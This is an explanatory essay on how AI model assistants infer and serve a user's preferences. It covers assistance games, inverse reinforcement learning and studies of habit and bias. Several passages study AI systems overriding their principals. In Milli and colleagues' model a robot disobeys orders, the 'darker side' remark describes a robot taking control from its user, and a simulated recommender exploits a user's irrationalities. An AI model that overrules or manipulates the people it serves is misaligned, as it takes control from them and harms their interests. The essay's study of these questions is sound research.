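In the third row, each error makes up only 6% of the pooled moves, so the good move wins the vote. If the model copied just one of those ten players, it would be in the second row, where that player's favourite error wins every time. Pooling makes many people's personal biases look like one person's random lapses, so the vote removes them.

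The first row matters most for an assistant with a single user. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can outperform a single expert if the expert makes mistakes at random and is otherwise perfect. Late at night, the editor misses any given typing error with a probability of 0.3. An assistant that had learned this exactly would also miss 30% of the errors at temperature 1, though not always the same ones. Near temperature zero it would catch them all, because she is more likely to catch an error than to miss it. But it would still leave in every "accomodate", since she always does. And if she became so tired that she missed six errors in ten, the assistant would miss every one at that same low temperature.

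The chess results show the limits of the vote. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because those players make less varied choices. They did find less variety in that set of games, but could measure it only in positions that came up often. Lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, presumably those where a weak player tends to make a losing mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and do not take it as evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

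Pooling had already helped with Goldberg's psychologists. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than that of the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the vote on a language model. They invented fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small model, on what the experts wrote. Near temperature zero, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because about 20 experts agree on each true answer while the other 80 give many different false ones.

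But real people often have the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a vote can't remove those. They describe two other ways in which a model can outperform its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, more of the model's data on law comes from lawyers and more of its data on medicine comes from doctors, so the model can give the better-informed answer even when most people would get the question wrong. A model may also combine facts that no one person knows together. One person might know the town where an author was born, and another might know which country that town is in.

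All of these remedies except removing random lapses depend on other people. Commercial chatbots learn from many writers, which is one reason they can spell words that a given user can't.

### Mistakes without the ignorance behind them

A copy can also make a person's mistakes even when it has the knowledge to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as input and predicts the move someone of that strength would make. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blundered when given a low rating but found the best move when only the rating was raised.

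They first tested whether the network represents the board less accurately when it imitates a weak player. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use the network's internal state to predict facts about the position, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes covered 172 chess concepts and were right about 96% of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed between the lowest rating and the highest.

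The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters and turns its internal state into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, the network went from finding the best move in 14.4% of positions to finding it in 82.8%, measured on positions it had not seen in training. The other layers had not changed, so they already held most of what the network needed to play well.

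This is strong evidence that the network's weak play doesn't come from weak knowledge, but the test was favourable. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that the network could already solve at a high rating. They also trained a separate last layer for each concept, which did much worse on positions involving other concepts. Most importantly, Maia-2 had learned from players of every strength, so it had many chances to learn what the weaker ones don't know. A network trained from scratch on one weak player's games might have no better knowledge to recover.

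But developers rarely start from scratch. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built all their personal models, including those of much weaker players, on a version of Maia that had learned from players rated around 1900. Starting from random weights made the predictions considerably worse, so the most accurate copy of a weak player began with knowledge from stronger players.

Language models may behave in a similar way. Jiao and colleagues cite work in which models playing novice students can still reason like experts, which is a problem for anyone who wants a realistic student but good for someone who wants help. An assistant that had learned from the editor's messages might write at 11 p.m. that it was too tired to go on, because that is what she writes, but its ability to work would not have declined. If it took the time of day as an input, as Maia-2 takes a rating, she could presumably get it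 back to work by setting the clock to 9 a.m.

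## Must an assistant share its user's tastes in order to serve them?

The editor would be glad to have an assistant that never got tired and spelled well. But an assistant that ignored her tastes would be little use to her, because they are part of what she wants. Giving it the same tastes would be an obvious way to prevent this, but it would make the assistant worse at serving many of her desires, though better at serving a few.

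### Whose coffee?

Coffee was Russell's example of an indexical goal, one that refers to whoever has it. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that what a person wants in such cases is to have a certain property, such as drinking coffee, and that we can't always restate this as wanting the world to be a certain way. His typical examples include wanting to be healthy, wealthy and wise, and wanting not to read admissions folders. (He was in the middle of graduate admissions at the time.)

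Philosophers often describe these properties with *centred worlds*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains, a centred world combines a world *w*, a time *t* and an individual *i*, who marks a position within that world. To want coffee is to want one's own position to be in the set

*C = {(w, t, i) : i drinks coffee at t in w}*

The editor and a desire-sharing assistant both want to be in *C*, so in one sense they want exactly the same thing, although different outcomes would satisfy them. A serving assistant wants to be in a different set:

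*S = {(w, t, i) : the editor drinks coffee at t in w}*

The condition no longer mentions *i*, the one who has the desire.

The encyclopedia also has an example in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Their desires differ, but both favour the worlds where A leads and B follows. The same is true of the editor and her serving assistant. So "it wants what she wants" can mean either that the two have the same desire or that the same outcomes satisfy them, and in the coffee case it can't mean both.

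People often want an assistant for the jobs they would rather not do, as Lewis would rather not read admissions folders. An assistant that took on his desire as its own would not want to read them either, and would be most reluctant to do the work he was keenest to hand over. For desires like this one, perfect alignment does make a poor assistant, provided that alignment means having the user's desires as one's own.

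An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting that the desire refers to anyone. Suppose the editor wants to write a novel. An assistant that shared her desire would want to write one itself. An assistant that understood only that a novel should get written might write it for her over the weekend, and she would still not have written a novel. To serve her, it has to help *her* write it, perhaps by reading her drafts or by keeping her other work away from her in the mornings.

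### Wanting the same thing and fighting over it

Shared desires can turn two agents into rivals. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant quotes a pledge by Francis I of France about the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both wanted Milan. Kant was arguing against people who thought the desire for happiness could be a universal practical law because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his own happiness, so people's aims differ, and if everyone acted on the desire, the result would be conflict.

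The same thing happens on a smaller scale when two people both want the last slice of chocolate cake. There would be no conflict if one of them preferred lemon cake, or if there were two slices. This kind of rivalry therefore arises only when each person wants the thing for themselves and there isn't enough for both. The editor's liking for short sentences needn't cause conflict with her assistant, because one page of short sentences can please them both.

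Software has no use for cake, but it could take on some of the editor's other desires, such as her desire to have the final say on a manuscript. If her assistant wanted the final say for itself, the two could keep undoing each other's edits until the book was due at the printer.

Robert Adams suggests another reason to keep the two sets of desires apart, in his half of Adams and Chang's *Conflict* (2009). He writes that you can do something for me because I want it or have asked for it, but that it is less clearly done for me if you wanted it just as much yourself. A friend who comes to the opera for your sake does you a favour that a fellow opera lover doesn't. Adams thinks such an act signifies respect and calls for gratitude partly because our wills can conflict. An assistant with no desires of its own could hardly do the editor a favour of that kind, though it could still help her in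 practical ways, such as getting opera tickets.

### How a robot can serve a taste it doesn't have

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots to learn what people value without taking on people's desires. They began with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function (a score for how good each outcome is) from her behaviour. A robot that adopted this function as its own would also adopt her indexical goals, such as getting coffee for herself, and they write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They therefore made the human's reward the robot's only objective, as in Russell's principles.

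They set this out as an assistance game. Step by step, it goes as follows:

1. Chance selects a starting state of the world, *s*, and a parameter, *θ*, that encodes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of *θ* was, but only the human sees which one came up.
2. The human and the robot look at the current state and each choose an action, *aᴴ* and *aᴿ*.
3. Both receive the same reward, *R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)*, and the world moves to a new state.
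4. Each sees what the other did. The robot revises its beliefs about *θ*, and they go back to step 2.

The robot serves the human even though they share a reward. The function *R* scores outcomes, including who ends up with the coffee, so both players get the same reward when the human has it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of strategies can have the robot choose based only on the state of the world and its beliefs about *θ*. In this model, then, the robot can do as well as possible by knowing enough about the human's tastes, and it gains nothing from sharing them.

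In one of their examples, a human can make two items in total, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot, which acts once after she does, can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple is worth *1 − θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Suppose she makes two staples if *θ* is below a third, one of each if it is between a third and two thirds, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer only that *θ* is below a third. The researchers showed that its best policy is then to act on the average value of *θ* in that range, which is one sixth. The table gives the expected value to her of each of the robot's options.

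| She makes | Average estimate of *θ* | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

After seeing a person make two staples, the robot makes 90. It has no preference for staples itself, and it isn't copying her, since she could never have made 90 of anything. When it is unsure whether she prefers staples or paperclips, it makes some of both.

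The human may also behave differently because the robot is learning from her. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she were alone she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn she gains 4.1 on the robot's. An assistant that copied what it saw would conclude that she makes one of each, which she would never do on her own. (Inverse reinforcement learning in its standard form makes a similar mistake, because it assumes that she acts as if no robot were there.)

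Researchers still use the same basic arrangement. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), only the human knows what shape she wants to build out of blocks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which each round has its own preference. The assistant sees what the human did and how much reward followed, but never the preference itself.

For a long time the framework worked only on very small problems, with perhaps ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to house-building in a version of the video game Minecraft, where a player might have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in mind. Only the human knows which house she wants, but both she and the assistant score a point for each correct block and lose one for each mistake. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the number of blocks she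 had to place or break from about 200 to 158, and the average share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one game it built the walls too high and, after the player broke a single block, removed the rest of the extra blocks itself, though it had no preference of its own about wall height.

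The job is easier in Minecraft than in most settings because each house is a definite grid of blocks, so it is clear whether a change brings the building closer to that grid. The editor has no such definite target for a good paragraph.

### Knowing a taste, having it and acting for it

Someone can know about a person's taste without sharing it, or share it without acting for that person's sake. In the case of the editor's lunch, a waiter who dislikes cheese can still know that she loves the cheese sandwich and bring her one. A colleague who also loves the sandwich may not know that she does, or may know and still take the last one.

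With her prose, the difference shows only in unusual cases, such as the ghostwritten speech or a change in her taste. Suppose she spends a summer reading Henry James and then wants longer sentences. An assistant that wrote short sentences because she liked them needs only to learn that she has changed her mind. One that wrote them because it liked them itself would have to be persuaded to stop, or would have to change its own taste to match hers. It might also be slow to notice the change if it judged her reaction to a page by its own.

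So the editor needs an assistant that knows her tastes and acts on them. Sharing her tastes matters only if it helps the assistant know them.

### Cars that drive like their owners

Driving is one of the few areas where researchers have tested whether people like a machine to act as they do. Drivers differ in how far they stay behind the car in front, for example, and much of the work on self-driving cars assumed that passengers would want the car to drive in their own style. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*

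The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. At a later session they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove four stretches in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of events and smoothed out some of the wobble in their steering. The students rated each ride on how much they would like it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead.

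On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but they mostly thought the style they preferred was theirs. On each stretch, between 80% and 93% of them chose the style they had rated as closest to their own driving, while between 46% and 67% failed to identify which one really was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual driving. After watching a replay of their own driving, one student complained about the space the car left when changing lanes, "more than I would have probably".

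Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. That goes a little further than such a small study can show. Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own, which would rarely happen if someone chose at random among four styles. The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two of the four stretches, and on another the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The high correlation could also arise because people who enjoy a ride tend to assume that it resembles their own driving. The simulator didn't move, so the students could not feel the car brake or turn.

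Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a more realistic simulator with a motion system to study how people want a car to steer along country roads, in two kinds of weather and with oncoming traffic. Ten of their 42 participants in Germany dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 experienced four driving styles, one of which mimicked their own, and showed a notable preference for a more passive style. The study could not confirm that people prefer a car that drives as they do. This supports the earlier result with about twice as many people and a different aspect of driving, though the sample is still small and has an average age of 29.

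Someone might want her car to drive more gently than she does because being a passenger is unlike being a driver. Basu and colleagues had expected a difference for this reason, and they cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when somebody else is in control. If that is the explanation, the people in these studies had two tastes, one for how they drive and another for how they are driven, and the car needs to serve only the second. (Part of the difference may be an attitude to risk, which is not obviously a taste.) A car that came to share its owner's taste for hard acceleration would have the wrong taste, and if it learned only by watching her drive, it would have no demonstrations of how she likes to be driven. Basu and colleagues therefore recommend that designers find other ways for people to tell the car what they want.

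### The cook who cannot taste

Somebody might object that an assistant that lacks its user's taste will serve that taste crudely. A cook who had lost the sense of taste could follow a recipe, but couldn't tell that today's tomatoes were sour and add some sugar. By the same reasoning, an assistant with no feeling for prose would be just as clumsy with the editor's sentences.

This cook can't taste salt, though, and the reply works only if the cook can taste it but doesn't enjoy it. A cook like that can still salt the soup for a guest who does. Likewise, the editor's assistant has to be able to tell a graceful sentence from a clumsy one to help with her style, but whether it prefers the graceful one for its own sake is a separate matter.

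A liking can still be useful information. If a cook with a palate much like the editor's enjoys the soup, the editor will probably enjoy it too. The more closely their palates agree, the more useful the cook's liking is. Suppose the cook ranks ten dishes by some method and serves the editor the top one. If the method's scores and the editor's liking for dishes both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *ρ* between them, then on average she will like that dish about 1.54 × *ρ* standard deviations more than one chosen at random. The correlations below are only for illustration.

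| How the cook chooses | Correlation with her liking | Improvement over a random dish |
|---|---|---|
| By its own palate, which is somewhat like hers | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| By a good model of her palate | 0.8 | 1.23 |
| By a palate identical to hers | 1 | 1.54 |

A perfectly shared taste does best here, but only because it perfectly predicts how much she will like a dish. A model that predicted this equally well would do no worse, because the formula has no term for whether the cook enjoys the food. A cook whose palate differs from hers in a regular way can also correct for the difference, for instance by adding more salt than it would like itself.

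A model of the user's tastes is probably enough when the assistant has seen many of her choices, her taste depends on things the assistant can measure, and she can easily correct it. The editor's lunch meets all of these conditions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which people worked with robots on recipes that the robots had to guess. People did better with a robot that treated the task as an assistance game than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One participant said that she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, and the assistance-game robot could use such hints. Neither robot could eat, but they only had to work out which recipe she had in mind, not judge how it would taste.

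Sharing the editor's taste would help an assistant most when her past choices are a poor guide and her verdict comes late. If she asked for help with her first poem, the assistant would have few examples to go on, and she might not be able to explain what she wanted until she saw it. A friend with the same taste in poetry would have an advantage, because they could try out a line and notice whether they liked it. A machine could get much of the same advantage from a detailed enough model of her reactions.

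The Minecraft assistant already does something like this. Laidlaw and colleagues gave it a neural network that predicts what the human will do next, and it uses those predictions to plan its own actions. They trained the assistant with a simulated player, and found that the best simulated players were partly imitations of real ones. A copy of the user can therefore be a useful part of an assistant that doesn't itself act as she would. For the editor's poem, such a copy could evaluate fifty drafts of a line overnight and select the three she was most likely to enjoy, and she could choose among them in the morning.

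## How can an assistant tell a lapse or a habit from a preference?

A copy of the editor can pick out good lines for her poem only if it predicts what she likes, and it has to learn that from what she does. But some of her actions are lapses, such as reading proofs half asleep, and others are habits, such as ordering lunch without looking at the menu.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring wishes from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give engineers a reward function for building an agent that performs well. They also pointed out that a reward function is often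 much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, as "she wants clean proofs" is much shorter than a record of all the editor's corrections.

An assistant that knew the editor's reward function could pursue her goals better than she does. But to find that function, it has to assume something about how well she pursues those goals. If it assumed she always makes the best choice, it would have to conclude she wanted every misprint she let through.

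### The usual model of an imperfect chooser

Most researchers assume instead that people choose well but not perfectly. In the usual model, the probability that a person picks option *a* rises with the exponential of its value to her, *V(a)*:

*P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))*

where the sum runs over all the options *b* open to her. The number *β* stands for how reliably she picks what is better for her. If it is zero she picks at random, and the larger it is, the closer she comes to always picking the best option.

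With two options, the odds that the editor picks the better one are exp(*β* × *d*), where *d* is the difference in value. Suppose she picks the cheese sandwich over the soup on nine days out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so *β* × *d* is ln 9, or about 2.2. An assistant can infer only this product from her choices. She might like the sandwich much more than the soup and choose carelessly, or like it only slightly more and choose with great care.

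In this model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is often true. But it also assumes that a user is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, so whatever she picks most often must be what she likes best. The model therefore allows for random lapses but not systematic biases.

Suppose that after 10 p.m. the editor approves 60% of the flawed proofs she sees and sends back the other 40%. Her assistant assumes that she does what she prefers 75% of the time, and it starts with even odds on whether she would rather leave misprints in. Each approval then triples the odds that she would, and each rejection divides them by three. After ten flawed proofs, with six approved and four sent back, the odds are 9 to 1 that she prefers to leave misprints in. After fifty, with thirty approved and twenty sent back, they are about 59,000 to 1. The assistant grows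 more confident with more evidence, even though she actually wants the misprints fixed.

Habits cause the same problem. *Creature of Habit*, a paper on measuring habits, explains that a goal may start a behaviour, but once the habit has formed, the person no longer needs the goal to continue. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (2026) discusses people who keep taking their usual route after a change in traffic has made it a poor one. They may be acting without a goal, or their goal may now be to avoid the effort of finding another route, and every trip they make is consistent with both explanations.

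Some designers treat the habit as the preference. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026), a paper on assistants that learn from past conversations, includes a basic prompt with this instruction for options the user has often chosen before: "assume this is their preference."

### When it pays to disobey

Even with this simple model, an assistant can sometimes do better by inferring what its user wants than by doing what she tells it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when. In each round of their model, a human orders a robot to take some action, and the robot either does so or does something else. As in an assistance game, the two share a goal that only she knows. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot tries to infer the weights from her orders, which she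 picks by the noisy rule above. (They write exp(value/*β*), so a large *β* in their paper means a more erratic human.)

They measured the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it does what she ordered, and its advantage over a robot that always obeys:

*advantage = average of (value of what the robot does − value of what she ordered)*

If the human always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes errs, the best robot considers all the weights that might explain her orders so far and takes the action with the highest average value, counting the more probable weights more heavily. In any round, this does at least as well on average as obeying, because the robot can still choose to obey. In the long run, it learns her weights and follows only the orders that are right.

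The robot's whole advantage over an obedient one comes from the times when it disobeys, since the two do equally well whenever it obeys. A more erratic user eventually gains more from such a robot, but she has to wait longer because the robot learns less about what she wants from each order.

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers. Suppose the editor has ruled five times on whether a certain author's footnotes should stay, and that each ruling is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. An obedient assistant follows her latest ruling and is right 75% of the time. An assistant that goes with the majority of the five is right more often:

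*10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90*

If she made the rulings late at night, when each is right only 40% of the time, the same method does harm.

| | Latest order | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order right 75% of the time | 75% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Each order right 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 15% |

In practice the assistant would probably have a mixture of daytime and late-night rulings. With three daytime rulings and two late ones, the majority of all five is right about 71% of the time, which is worse than a single daytime ruling. If the assistant ignores the late ones, the majority of the other three is right about 84% of the time. It could also learn from the late rulings, since the opposite of the majority of five late-night rulings is right 68% of the time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work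 supporting the general point that human irrationality can help an observer infer what a person wants if the observer models it correctly. But the assistant has to know which rulings are wrong more often than right, and an assistant that wrongly reversed all the editor's late-night orders would be much worse than an obedient one.

Milli and colleagues also studied robots with a wrong model of the person. A wrong *β* is harmless for a robot that uses whichever weights make the person's orders most probable, because the error scales all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the action the robot takes. It can mislead a robot that starts with prior beliefs about the weights, because *β* determines how much that robot trusts the person's orders over those beliefs.

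Overlooking something the human cares about is more dangerous for the robot than considering something she doesn't. Suppose the editor's assistant assumes that she cares only about a train's price and speed. She orders a ticket for a slower and more expensive train because it has a quiet carriage. No weighting of price and speed makes this the best train, so the assistant books her on another. In the simulations, robots that were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features that the human did not care about were more obedient, and still gained an advantage in the end.

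The researchers suggested a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, while checking whether its own method would have led it to the same actions if each order had been the first it received. If the robot's model is good, its method should nearly always agree with the orders. If it agrees less often than that, the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. All the simulated humans made the random kind of error that the model allows, and the researchers acknowledged that real people also err in other ways.

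### Opposite goals, same behaviour

It would help if an assistant could learn how its user errs by watching her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that watching is not enough. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which contains what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and tiredness. Her behaviour is then

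*π = p(R)*

They assume that the assistant knows *π* completely, so that it can predict what she would do in any situation. It still has to split *π* into a planner and a reward, and very different splits fit equally well. The editor catches most misprints by day and lets many through at night, and all of these explain it:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Clean proofs | Well by day, badly when tired |
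| Clean proofs by day, and misprints at night | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed rules, whatever she might want |
| To avoid everything she in fact does | As badly as possible |
| Misprints | Badly by day, better when tired |

To build the second of these explanations, give a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A perfect planner then does exactly what she does. To get from wanting clean proofs to wanting misprints, reverse the signs of both the reward and the planner. If *−p* is the planner that treats any reward the way *p* would treat its opposite, then

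*(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π*

Any reward function fits the observed behaviour *π* if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs *π*, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the assistant does next, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

A similar ambiguity can arise in ordinary life, even though these explanations look like tricks. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker. Only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense in either case, although the two goals are exact opposites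 in this hand.

One natural response is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such program can generate the person's behaviour with one short extra step, running the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The explanation that she wants nothing adds only a line or two to that program, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length, so simplicity can't be used to tell whether she wants clean proofs or misprints.

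They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones because it has to specify how strong every bias is. For instance, it must include the fact that an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture and is less convincing. The sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest one that works, if the editor's behaviour really does come from wanting clean proofs and getting tired. Physicists face the same difficulty in principle, since a "law" that merely listed every event would also fit all the evidence, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be only a couple of minus signs longer, and that difference is a poor basis for deciding whether to remove somebody's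 misprints.

### Where the missing assumptions can come from

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. An assistant needs some of these assumptions too, and *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful and a gloomy view of how many. On the hopeful view, developers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system can then make sense of everything people have written about the subject, from psychology papers to novels. On the gloomy view, the brain produces some biases and some preferences in much the same way, so a few examples won't separate them. For example, paying more for chocolate because one has just seen a high number is a bias, but it looks a lot like paying more because of a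 pretty box.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the hopeful view, at least for the biases in psychology textbooks. Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, commonly with the exp(*β* × value) model and one fixed *β* for every choice. Horter and colleagues had a language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and gave the choices that seemed more likely to be biased a lower *β* so that they counted for less. They tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

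Whatever fixed value of *β* the researchers used, the trained model gave the right answer only about 1.7% of the time, as expected if *β* can represent only random lapses. With the adjusted *β* it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised best, and by at most one point for the four on which it was little better than chance. For some biases the judge's scores had the wrong sign. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse these scores, which settled a question of sign much like the one that simplicity could not settle.

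However, the editor's choice about lunch can't be checked against a correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also draws on psychology, but it estimates a person's biases with a model of what she pays attention to.

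Comparing rested choices with tired ones helps only if the assistant assumes that the hour shouldn't change what the person wants. If the editor sends a page back at 9 a.m. and approves a similar one at 11 p.m., tiredness is the obvious explanation, but she could also care about misprints only in the morning. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that the hour shouldn't change what she wants from a proof. The same assumption would be wrong about lunch, because hunger does change what people want to eat. The comparison also misses errors that she makes at all hours, such as spelling "accommodate" with one *m*.

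### Asking her

The assistant could also ask people what they approve of and compare their answers with what they do. Sammy Martin suggested this comparison in a comment on Armstrong's post, because the same bias often doesn't affect both. For example, people put more weight on the near future when they act than when they describe what they want. Where the two differ, the assistant has evidence of a bias in at least one of them. Martin thought the assistant would still need some labelled examples, but perhaps far fewer.

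Asking works well for misprints, since the editor knows she doesn't want them, but less well for habits, because people can underestimate how much habit influences them. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) studied the everyday coffee drinking of 112 American college students. According to USC, Wood's university, the participants said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in prompting them to drink coffee. The researchers then recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and found that habit had as strong an influence as tiredness. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reports that paying people to judge accurately did not correct the mistake, and that people with stronger habits felt surer of their intentions, even though those intentions were worse at predicting what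 they did.

If the assistant asks the editor why she always orders the sandwich, she may confidently say she loves it, even if she orders it out of habit. The assistant might learn more by reading her the rest of the menu and seeing what she chooses.

### Learning from experiments, hers and the assistant's

People sometimes choose things to find out whether they like them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches films of every kind before she discovers she likes thrillers best. An observer who treated her early choices as preferences would think she had very broad tastes.

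How much the observer can learn depends on how she learns. If he knows only that her choices improve until, on average, she loses almost nothing by them, he can find out what is best for her by assuming that she likes whatever she chose last. But he isn't guaranteed to learn how much she likes anything else, because two people who both settle on thrillers may feel very differently about comedies. If she instead keeps choosing by the exp(*β* × value) rule as she learns, he can eventually work out how much she likes each kind of film relative to the others from the share of her choices it gets. Her lapses help him, because if she always watched her favourite, he would learn nothing about the rest. This works if her lapses follow that rule, but those caused by tiredness or habit do not.

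Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who learns from distorted experience. Suppose a diner remembers one bad meal in five as a good one. If half of a restaurant's meals are good, she remembers 60% as good (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), so she behaves exactly like an unbiased diner whose restaurant serves good meals 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only her choices can never tell the two diners apart, and in their simulations every method they tried did no better than a coin toss. An observer who also saw how good the meals were could tell. The editor's assistant has the same advantage with misprints, because it can read the proofs itself.

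Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to expose. The observer can make the user's favourite option fail repeatedly and see whether she gives it up. In the simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to separate biased users from unbiased ones quite reliably. A gentler version, which interferes only when the user picks the option herself, took 27 rounds but exposed unbiased users to about ten failures instead of 16. This kind of test can't detect some of the fixed biases, and nobody has tried it on real people. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and they would strictly prohibit inventing outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that the user has agreed to, with evidence she can check. The editor's assistant could show her a page she had approved at 11 p.m., with the misprints marked,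 and ask whether it should correct such errors in future.

An assistant that knows its user's weaknesses is risky even if it aims to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a "darker side" to the case for disobedience: the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. An assistant with other aims can exploit her weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000. Some features, such as the storyline, appeal to her preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, appeal to her irrationalities. One version of the system knew both and tried only to get her to finish the video. She finished about 77% of the videos it picked, and was worse off on average than if she had done something else. Another version picked the video she would like best. She finished only about 46% of those, but was better off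 for having watched. Both versions knew her preferences, and she fared differently because they had different goals.

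## Which of a user's wishes should an assistant serve when they conflict?

An assistant that knew everything the editor wanted and aimed only to serve her would still have to decide what to do when her wishes conflicted. On Monday she wants to work on a book's index on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes she wants to put it off. She means it both times, so the assistant can't dismiss either wish as a slip.

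### The index she will start tomorrow

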